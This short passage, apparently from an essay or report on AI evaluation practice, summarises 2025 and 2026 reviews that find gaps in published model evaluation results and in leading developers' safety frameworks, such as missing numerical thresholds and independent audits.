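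The three reports date from spring 2025, and all three researchers helped write the standard they applied. Newer reviews still find gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds systematic omissions in public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the updated safety frameworks of five leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.
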